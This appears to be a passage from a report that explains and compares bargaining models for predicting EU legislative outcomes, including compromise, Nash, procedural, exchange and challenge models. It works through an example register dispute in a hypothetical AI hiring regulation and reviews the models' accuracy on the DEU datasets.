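The Nash solution predicts an outcome of about 31, and the compromise model predicts about 63. Achen showed, however, that the compromise model's weighted average approximates the Nash solution when failing to agree would be very bad for everyone and each actor's losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and its position.

We can show this in the example by adding the same penalty for failure to every actor's calculation. It might represent wasted years of work, a damaged reputation, or the loss of the regulation's other provisions. A penalty of 10,000 is as bad as an outcome 100 points from an actor's position, since 100² = 10,000. The exponents are again power × salience.

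| Extra cost of failure for everyone | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| 10,000 | 56.1 |
| 100,000 | 62.0 |
| Without limit | 62.9 |

If C would lose a lot from a failed negotiation, it will accept outcomes well beyond 40. Its threat to walk away is then less credible, and the outcome depends on each actor's weight.

The outcome that maximises a product also maximises the sum of the logarithms, with each exponent becoming the weight on its own term. Call the extra penalty F and the rest of an actor's gain g. When F is very large compared with g, log(F + g) is close to log F + g/F. F is the same for all actors, so it drops out of the comparison between outcomes, leaving the sum of weight × g to maximise. The outcome affects g only through the squared distance, which reduces it.

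Minimise: sum of weight × (outcome − position)².

The compromise model predicts the average of the actors' positions, with each position weighted by the actor's power × salience. This average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances from those positions.

The choice between the two predictions therefore depends largely on how bad the participants think failure would be. If only the register were at stake, failure would mean no register, which C could accept. But the negotiators are settling the whole regulation, so if talks collapse over the register, C also loses any articles it likes. An expiring temporary law, or a deadline that governments have publicly promised to meet, makes failure worse. A government that dislikes the entire proposal may lose nothing if talks fail, and then the Nash solution with the reference point is the more sensible model.

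Other definitions of failure also move the prediction back towards the average. Schneider, Finke and Bailer distinguish the reference point from the disagreement point, the level of satisfaction an actor compares with a deal. They set the disagreement point at the satisfaction each actor could expect from a random draw in which every actor had an equal chance of getting its way. In the example, a draw among the four positions would give an average outcome of 62.5, with considerable risk around it. If losses are squared, all four actors prefer a certain 62.5 to the draw by the same amount. The unweighted Nash solution is then 62.5, the plain mean.

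### Letting the rules decide

Procedural models start from who may propose a text and whose consent it needs. In the simplest version, all the players know one another's positions, and the Commission makes an offer that the Council and Parliament can only accept or reject. Each of the two accepts any text that is at least as good for it as the reference point, as in Häge and Toshkov's model.

These texts form the actor's acceptance set, which extends equally far on both sides of its position. B's position is 50, and its set runs from 0 to 100. C's set ends at 40, while A and Parliament would accept anything on the scale.

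A proposal needs both A and B to reach six votes. B is closer to existing law than A, so it would be the first of the two to refuse as the Commission asked for more, which makes it the pivotal government. The Commission can propose 90, its own favourite outcome, and B will vote for it because 90 is 40 points from B's position, while having no register is 50 points away. Parliament, at 80, also agrees. C votes against but is outvoted, so the procedural prediction is 90.

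That prediction still holds if Parliament and the Council can amend the text jointly, because a lower figure would be worse for A, whose votes are needed, and a higher one would be worse for B and Parliament. If the subject required unanimity, however, C would become pivotal and the prediction would fall to 40.

Suppose the forecaster learns that B wants 40 instead of 50. B's acceptance set then ends at 80, so the Commission must lower its offer to 80. The compromise prediction becomes (598 − 2.4 × 10) / 9.5 = 574 / 9.5, or 60.4.

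| Model | B at 50 | B at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| Compromise model | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Nash with reference point, unweighted | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Procedural model | 90 | 80 |

The procedural prediction fell four times as far as the compromise prediction. It stays the same as B moves from 50 to 45, because B's acceptance set still reaches 90, and then drops two points for every further point B moves. A small mistake about the pivotal government's position can therefore cause a large error in the prediction, while a mistake about C's position causes none because the majority can ignore C. Researchers still dispute how much of the procedural models' poor record is due to measurement error.

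The outcome here also depends on how much the parties would lose if negotiations failed. If B, at 40, has other reasons to want the regulation, it will accept a register beyond 80 to save the rest of the law, and the Commission can get 90 again.

The treaty rules also leave room for disagreement about who sets the agenda. In a procedural model by Bernard Steunenberg and Torsten Selck, Parliament opens the negotiation with the Council under codecision. In the example, Parliament would then ask for 80, its own position, and B would accept whether its own position was 50 or 40. This version is much less sensitive to B's position, but its prediction differs by 10 points from that of the Commission-led version in the original example. A forecaster using a procedural model must first decide which account of the procedure is right.

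### Trading one issue for another

All these calculations treat the register as a separate dispute. But negotiators can give way on one article in return for a concession on another, as the presidency and the rapporteur did when they swapped the audit for a more detailed register. Frans Stokman and Reinier Van Oosten's 1994 position exchange model allows for such trades.

The exchange model starts from the compromise prediction on every issue and identifies pairs of actors who could both do better by trading. In Dijkstra and colleagues' account, an actor's loss on an issue is the issue's salience to that actor times the distance between the actor's position and the outcome, and its total loss is the sum over all issues. Two actors can trade if they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues and differ in how important they consider one issue relative to the other.

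Bloc C and Parliament meet those conditions. On the register, C's position is 20 and Parliament's is 80, on either side of the expected outcome of 62.9. Suppose that on the audit C also wants less than the expected outcome and Parliament wants more. C's salience on the audit is 0.8 and Parliament's is 0.2. By giving way on the audit, Parliament can lower the expected outcome there by at most 9.5 points. In return, C supports a fuller register, which raises the expected outcome on the register by 5 points, from 62.9 to 67.9.

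C gains 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 on the audit and loses 1.0 × 5 = 5.0 on the register, a net gain of 2.6.

Parliament gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on the register and loses 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9 on the audit, so its net gain is also 2.6.

C would have accepted a shift of up to 7.6 points on the register in return for that concession, and Parliament would have settled for as little as 2.1. The model sets the shift at 5 points because that gives both partners equal gains. To keep its side of the bargain, C behaves as if it wanted about 44 on the register instead of 20.

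The computer lists every such trade between every pair of actors and carries out the one with the largest gain. It then removes the trades in which either partner would have to concede again on the same issue, and repeats the process until the list is empty. Finally, it averages the new positions to produce the predictions.

The model's weakness is that the trades it predicts can harm actors outside them. Bloc B wanted 50 on the register, but the trade moved the outcome from 13 to 18 points away from that position, and nobody compensated B. If B also favoured a strict audit, it lost on both issues. In the DEU data, the harm that the predicted trades did to outsiders was about twice as large as the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a norm of consensus.

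Dijkstra and colleagues therefore built a version in which groups trade and may not hurt certain others. They applied it to 148 issues from proposals with at least two disputes. Its prediction differed from the compromise model's on 65 issues when they protected only the members of the trading groups, and on 8 when they allowed no actor to lose. Deals that benefit two sides and harm nobody else seem scarce, at least within a single proposal. The model doesn't account for favours that governments repay on a different file.

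### Threats and concessions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model assumes a harsher kind of politics. It grew out of research on war in the 1980s, and it treats a negotiation as a series of confrontations between pairs of actors. Each actor asks whether it would gain by pressing another to adopt its position. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, gives this formula for the value of a challenge:

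The value of challenging a target is the target's salience × (chance of winning × value of winning + chance of losing × value of losing) + (1 − target's salience) × value of winning.

The last term accounts for the possibility that a target that cares little about the issue may give in without a fight. The challenger compares this value with the value of leaving the target alone.

Suppose Parliament considers challenging bloc C over the register. Its chance of winning depends on who would support it. Each actor backs whichever side is closer to its own position, with a force equal to its power × salience × the difference between its distances from the two sides. A is 20 points from Parliament and 80 from C, so it adds 1.5 × 60 = 90 to Parliament's side. Parliament adds 3.6 × 60 = 216, and C resists with 2.0 × 60 = 120. B is equally far from both and stays out.

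Parliament's chance of winning = (90 + 216) / (90 + 216 + 120) = 306 / 426 = 72%.

In this example, winning is worth 60 points, the distance between the two positions, and losing is worth −60. If Parliament does nothing, C stays where it is, which is worth 0. C's salience is 1.0, so it always resists, and challenging C is worth about 26 points to Parliament. By the same calculation, challenging Parliament is worth about −18 points to C. Both sides can see that Parliament has the advantage, so C offers a concession. In the model, the concession's size is the distance multiplied by the ratio of the two absolute values: 60 × 17.6 / 26.2, or about 40 points, which would move C from 20 to 60.

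B also presses C, and the same arithmetic for this pair gives a concession of just 14 points. In this model, an actor that faces several equally enforceable demands accepts the one that requires the smallest move, so C settles at about 34 if only B and Parliament press it. The computer goes through every pair in this way, updates the positions and starts another round.

In one real case, ten European Community governments disagreed about how long to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted 4 years; Belgium, Ireland and Greece wanted 7; and France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted 10. Bueno de Mesquita's published prediction from the challenge model was 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments kept negotiating for longer. They agreed on 8.83. The compromise formula gives 7.4 with the same figures for power and salience, so the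 challenge model did better in this case, but Bueno de Mesquita had chosen the case to illustrate his model.

Others have had trouble checking the model because Bueno de Mesquita never published the computer code, which a former company of his owns. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reconstructed the model from his books and articles. Their version matched most of the published results for the car dispute, and its forecast after one round was 8.4 years. It then gave 9.9 for four rounds, followed by 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6, with no sign of settling, so the forecast depends on when the user stops. Some results also changed substantially with the assumed probability that an unchallenged actor stays put, a number that has no firm basis in the model. The reconstruction also failed to reproduce a later published example.

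Bueno de Mesquita has since replaced the model with one that has a fourth input, resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor that would rather have no deal than compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal. The players are unsure whether their opponents will use coercion or fight back, and they learn from each round. He expects such models to work less well in settings such as the EU, where the same people meet repeatedly and trade votes.

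### What a forecaster has to find out

Every model needs the disputed issues and the actors' positions on them. The other requirements differ.

| Model | Power | Salience | Reference point | Voting rule and agenda-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | No | No | No | No |
| Compromise model | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the power index |
| Nash with reference point | Optional | Optional | Yes | No |
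| Procedural model | Votes only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position exchange | Yes | Yes, on at least two issues | No | Only through the power index |
| Challenge model | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the power index |

The voting rule is public, and forecasters can calculate voting power from it once they have chosen a power index. They need to do some legal reading to find the reference point, which may be an older EU law, 27 different national laws or no law at all.

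Positions and salience are harder to get. The DEU researchers interviewed people who were following the proposal, mostly officials in the Commission, the Council and the governments' offices in Brussels. Each interviewee named the disputed issues, placed the actors on a scale for each issue and rated how much each actor cared about it. Interviews lasted 100 minutes on average, according to Schneider, Finke and Bailer. Ideally they took place before the decision, so that knowing the result could not bias the answers.

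A forecaster can conduct the same interviews while a file is still being negotiated and check the answers against documents. Governments circulate position papers and comment on drafts in the Council's working party. Parliament's draft report and amendments are public. Heavy lobbying by a minister or a long list of amendments on one article suggests high salience, though it may be a bluff.

The DEU positions describe where actors stood shortly before the Council adopted its common position, when most of them had made up their minds, but many governments have no position yet on the day the Commission publishes a proposal. Schneider, Finke and Bailer filled such gaps by placing the actor halfway between the reference point and the Commission. If bloc C's position were unknown, that rule would put it at 45 instead of 20 and raise the compromise prediction from 62.9 to 68.2. An actor that has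 stated no position may be indifferent, but it may also be a future opponent that is still reviewing the proposal.

One remedy is to run a model many times with slightly different inputs and report the spread of results, as Bueno de Mesquita does. If the forecaster knows only that B wants something between 40 and 50, the compromise prediction ranges from 60.4 to 62.9 and the procedural one from 80 to 90. These ranges don't overlap, so better information about B would not settle which model to believe.

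## How accurate have the models been?

When researchers tested these models on past EU negotiations, the simplest ones did best. The compromise model is typically off by about 20 points on the 0–100 scale, and the plain mean of the actors' positions does roughly as well. Models derived from the treaty rules have usually done worse. Political scientists disagree about why. The rules may matter less than theorists assumed, or the data may be too imprecise to show how much they matter.

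### How researchers made the data

Most of the evidence comes from the DEU datasets. The first covers 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals from before the EU grew from 15 to 25 members in 2004. The second raised the total to 125 proposals, about half of them from after that enlargement. DEU III added only 16 more, for a total of 141 proposals and 363 issues, so recent lawmaking makes up a small part of the data.

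Many of the people the researchers interviewed had taken part in the negotiations. According to Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), the interviewees placed the actors, existing law and the final outcome on each scale. The datasets record each of these positions as a single number with no margin of error. They also treat the Commission and Parliament as one actor each. On a few issues the researchers asked about Parliament's political groups separately, but the interviewees saw little difference between them.

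Experts' ratings of each government's power give a rough idea of how much two experts' numbers might differ. In *Power in the European Union*, Golub (2020) reports that 15 experts rated the governments on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ratings ranged from 0 to 95 for Luxembourg and from 0 to 80 for Austria. The experts probably differed in part because they had different policy areas in mind. A government's position on one clause should also be easier to judge than its power in general.

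Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewers asked experts for exact scores when the experts could only rank the options. They also suspected that the negotiators had discussed options missing from the scales. Members of the project disagreed about whether it made sense to calculate squared distances from these scores.

The researchers included only issues on which the actors disagreed and only proposals that ended in a decision. The data therefore exclude provisions that everyone accepted and proposals that the Commission withdrew.

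### Which models came closest

For *The European Union Decides*, several teams applied their models to the same 162 issues, and Achen compared the errors. Pure bargaining models did best and purely procedural ones worst. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary, mixed models did worse the more procedure they included. The compromise model had the lowest error of all.

The challenge model, which represents threats and forced concessions, did only slightly better than the procedural models. This was surprising because Bueno de Mesquita and Stokman had found it at least as accurate as the compromise and exchange models in a 1994 comparison on a small set of Council decisions. The differences were not statistically significant, and Schneider and colleagues attribute the earlier result to luck.

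In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, Bueno de Mesquita (2004) questioned whether the project had measured the variables equally well for every theory. He later tested his newer model on EU data and reported that it outperformed its competitors in most tests. But one of the model's critical variables varied in only nine of the cases, so the tests could show little about what that variable adds.

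Achen proposed a minimum standard: a model should beat very simple baselines that contain no theory. Golub points out that the compromise model fails this standard, because the plain mean was just as accurate on the same issues. Schneider and colleagues compare such baselines to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. That rule is often right, but it doesn't explain the weather, so forecasters can't tell from it when it will stop working.

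The models' accuracy also differs greatly between types of law, which the averages don't show. Golub calculated the compromise model's error separately for each procedure, measuring power with the Shapley-Shubik index. Parliament only gives an opinion under the consultation procedure. Codecision is today's ordinary legislative procedure.

| Procedure and Council voting rule | Issues | Main subject | Error | Error with best-fitting power scores |
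|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation, qualified majority | 55 | Agriculture | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Consultation, unanimity | 39 | Justice and home affairs | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Codecision, qualified majority | 56 | Internal market | 27.3 | 19.4 |
| Codecision, unanimity | 12 | Internal market | 19.2 | 6.1 |

Over all 162 issues, these errors average 22.9 points. AI and data laws mostly go through codecision with a qualified majority, the procedure with the highest average error, 27.3 points. That exceeds the 25-point benchmark for always answering 50, although the error from that answer would probably be larger in the DEU data, because many outcomes are at the ends of the scale. Still, 27 points is a poor result for a method that requires hours of interviews.

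The last column shows the results of Golub's search for better power scores. Golub used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and slightly alters the best solutions found so far, to search for the 17 scores that gave the smallest error under each procedure. The 15 governments, the Commission and Parliament each had one score.

Under codecision with a qualified majority, the algorithm chose implausible scores: 100 for Sweden, 95 for Ireland and 83 for Finland, but 0 for France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. It had adjusted 17 numbers to fit 56 outcomes, and only 12 in the smallest group, so it almost certainly fitted chance patterns in the sample. When Golub restricted each score to the range that the experts had given, the error for codecision with a qualified majority was 22.9.

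The exercise is more useful for showing the limit of the compromise model's accuracy. Even with power scores chosen after the event to make it as accurate as possible, the model missed by more than 19 points on the type of law most relevant to this report. A better theory of who is powerful in Brussels would therefore not make the model precise. Either the outcomes depend on something that a weighted average leaves out, or the positions and outcomes in the data are wrong by a fair amount.

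Thomson's 2011 book repeated the comparison with the larger second dataset. This time the models with the lowest errors were the plain mean and a version of the Nash solution without a reference point, which is itself a kind of average.

The Consensus model, which Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi introduced in 2025, again tries to account for procedure. Negotiations open at the Commission's position, and each government decides whether to challenge it. If any do, Parliament chooses one of their suggestions as the starting point for the next round. The talks end when nobody objects. In the register example, they would open at 90. If blocs B and C objected and suggested 60 and 40, Parliament, which wants 80, would presumably choose 60, and the governments would then decide whether to challenge that.

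Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi tested the Consensus model on the DEU III issues. Its mean absolute error was lower than that of two models that guess at random, and about as low as those of the best bargaining models. Random guesses are easy to beat, because if outcomes and guesses are both spread evenly over the scale, a random guess misses by 33 points on average, eight more than a constant guess of 50. The Consensus model's similar accuracy to the bargaining models is more interesting, because it describes a quite different process. When two accounts of how negotiators reach a deal have similar errors, accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

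### A test where failure was costly

A weighted average should work best when a collapse of the talks would badly hurt every party, as the penalty calculations for the register showed. Franchino and Mariotto (2022), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, tested the models on negotiations of that kind, using 35 disputed issues from reforms of the EU's rules on national deficits and debts between 1997 and 2013. Failure in 1997 would probably have kept some countries out of the euro. During the debt crisis after 2009, it would have delayed bailouts and might have broken up the eurozone.

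They used two versions of the procedural model. In the usual version, the Commission needs the consent of certain actors, and existing law limits what they will accept. In the other, failure is so harmful that existing law no longer limits what they will accept. The Commission then gets the outcome it likes most among those that these actors would not jointly agree to replace. With bloc B at 40, the prediction for the register rises from 80 to 90.

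| Model | Mean absolute error | Standard deviation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| Procedural, failure costly | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| Plain mean | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Nash without reference point | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Minimax (smallest loss for the worst-off actor) | 30.7 | 23.1 |
| Procedural, usual version | 31.4 | 38.5 |
| Nash with reference point | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Prediction that existing law stays | 59.3 | 37.9 |

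The models that give existing law a large role did badly because they predicted too little change. Existing law was at 0 on every issue and the actual outcomes averaged 59, but the Nash solution with a reference point predicted an average of 31. On issues that required unanimity, however, this model had the lowest error of any model. A single government could block those measures, as the formula assumes.

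The procedural model with costly failure seems nearly as good as the compromise model, although its errors varied much more. It came closer to the outcome on 18 issues, while the compromise model came closer on 11, and they tied on 6. The procedural model was often exactly right, because it predicts a position that some actor holds, but it could also miss by most of the scale. The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough calculation of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight.

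Average squared error ≈ (mean absolute error)² + (standard deviation)².

Compromise model: 18.5² + 17.5² ≈ 650.

Procedural, failure costly: 20.0² + 30.2² ≈ 1,310.

Someone who knew the average outcome in advance and predicted 59 every time would have had an average squared error of about 1,440. The compromise model reduces that error by more than half, the plain mean by about a third, and the procedural model by less than a tenth. The best choice of model depends on the user. A company choosing a single product design might want the highest chance of an exact answer, while one setting aside money for compliance should worry more about being wrong by 70 points.

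The gap between the two procedural versions also comes from only seven of the 35 issues, since their results were the same on the other 28. The costly-failure version was closer to the outcome on six of those seven, which made its average error 11 points lower.

Issues under the ordinary legislative procedure were the hardest to predict. The models' average error on them was 30.8 points, compared with 24.1 under consultation with a qualified majority and 20.1 under unanimity. Franchino and Mariotto warn against generalising from so few issues and see no clear pattern in the earlier contests. However, Golub's figures for the compromise model also show the largest errors under codecision with a qualified majority.

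In 2019, Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer analyzed some of the same reforms and came to the opposite conclusion about existing law. They found that a procedural model with a reference point was the most accurate. They had identified only about a third as many disputes and combined them into three broad dimensions. Franchino and Mariotto suggest that existing law may seem less important when researchers split a reform into many small issues, because failed negotiations mean losing the whole package rather than a single issue. The ranking of the models can depend on how finely a researcher divides the proposal.

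### Can bad measurements favour the wrong model?

Poor predictions can come from a wrong model or from wrong inputs. Junge and Koenig (2007) urged researchers to specify the actors' preferences more accurately, and Slapin later used simulations to study the effects of specifying them inaccurately.

He simulated negotiations in which a procedural model was true by design. Two players, one representing the Council and the other a more ambitious Commission or Parliament, settle 150 issues. Existing law is always at 0, the Council's position is between 0 and 60, and the other player's is between 40 and 100. The ambitious player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as the Commission does in the simplest procedural model. If the Council wants 40 and the other player wants 90, the outcome is 80, which is as far from the Council's position as existing law is.

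Slapin then added random errors to the positions, existing law and the outcomes, as if imperfectly informed experts had reported them. He ran a regression to see whether the take-it-or-leave-it formula, which had produced the original outcomes, explained the reported ones better than the Nash solution did. He did this 1,000 times for each size of error.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Runs in which the true model had the larger effect |
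|---|---|
| 2 points | All |
| 4 points | 77% |
| 8 points | Under 2% |

The true model predicts less accurately than the Nash solution because, as in the register example, its formula magnifies mistakes about the pivotal actor. If an expert puts the Council at 45 instead of 40, the predicted offer rises by 10 points, but the average of the two players' positions rises by only 2.5. With errors of 8 points in the inputs, the offer formula's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 9 for the Nash solution.

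Slapin expects at least 8 points of error in the DEU data, but no one can check this with the datasets. If he is right, even a perfect theory's predictions would appear to be far off. In his simulation, the model that had generated every outcome was still off by 14 points, not counting errors in the outcomes.

In a second simulation, on influence, Parliament and a Council of seven governments had equal weight in the outcome, and every position again had an error of 8 points. Researchers usually calculate the Council's position by averaging its members' positions, which cancels out some of the errors.

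Standard deviation of the error in the Council's average = 8 / √7 = 3.0.

Parliament has only one recorded position, so its error stays at 8. In 92% of the runs, the regression wrongly made the Council look more powerful. When Slapin corrected for this bias in the second DEU dataset, the estimated influence of Parliament and of the Commission roughly doubled from less than a quarter of the Council's.

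The correction requires assuming how large the errors are. The argument also assumes that the errors for different governments are independent. If one expert places all the governments and misunderstands the scale, the errors won't cancel out. A reviewer of Slapin's paper suggested that Parliament's position might be measured more accurately than the Council's, because the experts reported it directly, while researchers have to infer the Council's from its members' positions.

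Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, replied that Slapin's results depend on an unrealistic assumption about how positions are distributed. They generated data with positions more like those observed in the EU. When decisions in these data followed the procedural model, that model made the most accurate predictions, even with large measurement errors. They concluded that the earlier findings were probably sound, but argued against discarding procedural models.

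Slapin's simulations show that a false model can predict outcomes better than a true one when the data contain fairly modest errors. The compromise model's better record therefore does not by itself prove that negotiators behave as it assumes. Leinaweaver and Thomson's reply makes it less likely that data errors explain the model's better record in the DEU comparisons.

Franchino and Mariotto later found the same fragility with real positions. They moved some of the recorded positions at random and recalculated the predictions. They also assumed in turn that each model was perfectly correct, so that any error came from the altered positions. The average error was then 3.3 points for the compromise model and 10.3 for the procedural model with costly failure. When they added increasingly large random errors to the actual data, that procedural model fell from second place to third from last.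 On an issue with only two options, misplacing a single pivotal government can move the model's prediction from one end of the scale to the other.

The dispute matters less to a forecaster than to a theorist, who wants to know how the EU works and would be misled by good predictions from a wrong model. A forecaster's information about actors' positions is at least as uncertain as the DEU data. If procedural models are correct but predict badly when the inputs are slightly wrong, the weighted average is still the better tool. Franchino and Mariotto similarly advise using the procedural model if you are confident about the actors' positions, and a bargaining model if you aren't.

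### Is any of this forecasting?

In the contests on the DEU data and the fiscal rules, researchers calculated the predictions after the negotiators had reached a decision, so they could have adjusted a model to fit the known outcomes. This risk is smaller for the compromise model than for most, because its formula dates from 1991, before any of the DEU data existed, and has no adjustable parameters. The researcher does choose a power index, but the plain mean performs about as well without one. By contrast, the algorithm selected Golub's best-fitting power scores because they matched the known outcomes.

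Experts interviewed after a decision may also misjudge what governments originally wanted because they know the result. An expert who places the final law at 60, for example, might think that a government had wanted 60 all along. Such mistakes pull the recorded positions towards the outcome and lower the error of any model that averages them.

Franchino and Mariotto reconstructed the governments' opening positions from documents, in some cases more than twenty years later. One issue was when a recession should excuse a country from the deficit rules. Germany and the Netherlands wanted an automatic exemption only if the economy had shrunk by at least 2% in a year. Belgium, France and Italy wanted to leave the matter to the Council, as existing law did. The final regulation contained the 2% threshold but also allowed exemptions for milder recessions. Franchino and Mariotto therefore placed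 the outcome at 50 instead of near 100, where a clear win for Germany and the Netherlands would have been.

That decision was reasonable, and it visibly affected the scores. Both procedural models had predicted 0, so placing the outcome at 100 would have added 50 points to their error on this issue and 1.4 points to their average error over all 35 issues. The compromise model led the better of the two by only 1.5 points.

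Forecasting on the day of the proposal is harder than what any of these researchers did, because governments can still change their minds, whereas the DEU positions date from late in the Council's talks. Averaging reduces the effect of scattered mistakes about individual governments, but not of a shift they all share. In the register example, the three Council blocs together have 62% of the weight, so if all three become 20 points more cautious during the talks, a compromise prediction based on their early positions will be about 12 points too high.

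The forecaster also has to predict which issues the negotiators will dispute. The contests supplied the list of issues. Before anyone has responded to the hiring regulation, it may not be obvious that governments will propose self-testing, or that Parliament will want to extend the audit to every system. A forecaster who didn't anticipate Parliament's demand would end the scale at the Commission's position. A forecaster might also predict the outcome of a dispute that never happens, and no mean absolute error in this literature includes such mistakes.

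Forecasts made in advance could show how much accuracy is lost. Schneider and colleagues note that people have used bargaining models extensively for political forecasting and strategic advice. Bueno de Mesquita designed his newer model for such uses, and it can produce separate forecasts for different conditions. But the forecasts would be evidence of accuracy only if all of them were published before the outcomes were known. A consultant who publishes only the successes can make any model appear accurate. Bueno de Mesquita's car-emissions case has this weakness because he hand-picked it.

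### What a 20-point error means in practice

If a model predicts 50 on the audit scale for the hiring regulation, an error of 20 points in either direction covers both self-testing (30) and the Commission's independent auditor (70). A company deciding whether to hire an auditor learns only that the outcomes at either end of the scale are less likely.

The same 20-point error would matter less on other scales. In a dispute over a fine of between €0 and €10 million, it would amount to €2 million, and the forecast could still be useful for planning. Larger errors are also common. In the fiscal negotiations, an error of 36 points was only one standard deviation above the compromise model's average error.

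Two forecasters with the same mean absolute error of 20 can also have very different records. One who predicts 80 on five yes-or-no issues that all end at 100 misses by 20 each time but favors the correct option on all five. Another who predicts 100 on all five, when four end at 100 and one at 0, is exactly right four times and completely wrong once. A forecaster should therefore report how often the predicted option became law, as well as the mean error.

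Testing the models only on controversial issues makes them look less accurate than they would across a whole law. Suppose the hiring regulation has 30 articles, and negotiators dispute 3 of them while the other 27 pass as everyone expected. An error of 20 points on each disputed article then averages only 2 points across the whole law. Much of a law's content may therefore be easier to predict than the disputed issues suggest, though forecasts of undisputed articles are of little use to most people.

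Excluding failed proposals has the opposite effect. Schneider and colleagues concede that it may have exaggerated how consensual EU decision-making is. The compromise model assumes that the actors will meet somewhere in the middle, and the researchers tested it only on negotiations that ended in agreement. It would have predicted a numerical outcome for every disputed clause of the ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law.

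Any figure from these models is therefore conditional. The compromise prediction of 63 for the register means that the outcome will probably be between about 40 and 85 if the regulation passes and the register is still the point in dispute. The chance that the regulation passes has to be estimated separately, for example from the adoption rates for proposals of the same age and stage.

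## Does caring more about an issue, or public attention to it, change the outcome?

Salience may explain some of the models' usual 20-point error. The compromise model already includes actor salience, or how much a negotiator cares about an issue. None of the formulas includes public salience, or how much attention a proposal gets from the public and the media. But that attention can change what governments want, how much they care and whether they dare to settle.

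How much a government cares about an issue can differ from how much public attention the issue gets. A government might fight hard over the format of the hiring regulation's register even if no newspaper covers it, and a proposal with heavy press coverage can contain articles that no minister has paid attention to.

Knowing how much each actor cares about an issue (its salience) seems to improve forecasts of a law's content by a point or two at best. Public attention is more clearly linked to whether the Commission keeps or drops a proposal than to what the final law contains.

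### Measuring how much people care

The DEU experts rated how salient each issue was to each actor, from 0 to 100. An expert on farming and an expert on asylum might both give Spain an 80 and mean different things by it. In *How the European Union does not work*, Golub regrets that nobody asked the experts to rank all the issues against one another, though he doubts that any expert could have done so. The ratings also partly reflect whether a government took part in the dispute. Governments with a position on an issue had an average salience of 58, compared with 11 for those without one.

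Researchers usually measure public salience by counting newspaper mentions. Reh and colleagues counted references to each file in English, German, French and Italian newspapers, from the Commission's proposal to the file's end. Such a count can't show which article of the law drew the attention. Adoption also makes news, so a law may have a high count because it passed. Ovádek, Lampach and Dyevre (2020), in *What's the talk in Brussels?*, instead measure attention to EU issues from daily news coverage, which is closer to what a forecaster can follow during negotiations.

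Surveys ask citizens directly, but mostly about broad subjects such as migration or EU membership. They have no category for a clause on software audits. A researcher who scores public attention as zero for every file without a survey category will misclassify some that newspapers covered heavily.

Warntjen (2012), in *Measuring salience in EU legislative politics*, compared expert interviews, text analysis and media coverage as measures of salience for a large number of proposals and found that they often gave different values. Beyers, Dür and Wonka (2017), in *The political salience of EU policies*, looked at 125 EU policies and found that what mattered to citizens, the media, interest groups and policymakers differed considerably, though there were some connections. Press coverage is therefore a poor substitute for asking what a minister cares about.

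### A small gain in accuracy

The best evidence that actor salience helps to predict outcomes comes from *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, in which Schneider and colleagues tested four versions of the Nash solution on the 162 issues of the first DEU dataset. The symmetric version treats all actors alike. A second gives more weight to governments that face a powerful and ideologically distant parliamentary committee at home, a third weights actors by voting power, and a fourth uses salience. As a baseline, the researchers predicted the median position, which has half the actors on either side.

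| Model | Average error, all issues | Average error, codecision with qualified majority | Exact predictions | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median position | 27.2 | 30.4 | 54 | 63 |
| Symmetric Nash | 21.0 | 23.7 | 33 | 70 |
| Nash with domestic constraints | 22.9 | 26.3 | 29 | 63 |
| Nash with voting power | 25.5 | 27.7 | 58 | 74 |
| Nash with salience | 19.5 | 21.4 | 31 | 73 |

The salience model had the lowest average error, but it was only 1.5 points lower than the symmetric version's, and the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.93. The gap grew to 2.3 points under codecision with a qualified majority, the usual procedure for AI and data laws. The symmetric version was slightly better on agricultural issues. The article gives the salience model an error of 34.2 on internal market issues, which is probably a misprint, since the other figures imply about 23.2.

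The voting-power model was exactly right almost twice as often as the salience model, but its average error was six points higher. It did worst when governments had split into opposing camps, where predicting the wrong camp's position produces a large error. Models that predict a compromise avoid the largest errors. That explains why the salience model beat the voting-power model, but not why it beat the symmetric model, which also predicts compromises.

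Schneider and colleagues explain the remaining advantage by arguing that salience is a close proxy for impatience. They start from a well-known model in which two parties take turns making offers and lose something with every round of delay. Each party's patience is the share of a deal's value it keeps if the deal comes one round later.

First proposer's share = (1 − other's patience) / (1 − own patience × other's patience).

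If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%. If the proposer's own patience falls to 0.8, its share drops to 0.1 / 0.28, or 36%. A government that badly needs a result therefore accepts less. Schneider and colleagues conclude that caring more makes an actor weaker, whereas the compromise model assumes the opposite.

The two views can move a forecast in opposite directions. When bloc A's salience on the register rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the compromise prediction rose from 62.9 to 68.0, towards A's position. A crude way to represent the other view is to divide power by salience instead of multiplying them. The prediction then falls from 73.1 to 66.9 as A's salience rises.

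The errors in the table aren't enough to determine whether salience is a strength or a weakness. The salience model also uses voting power to estimate who is likely to make the first offer, so its results don't isolate the effect of salience. The researchers didn't run the same formula twice, once each way. The salience formula they printed cannot change the prediction on a single issue, so their calculations must have included salience in some other way, perhaps by linking issues. That makes it hard to say what produced the improvement.

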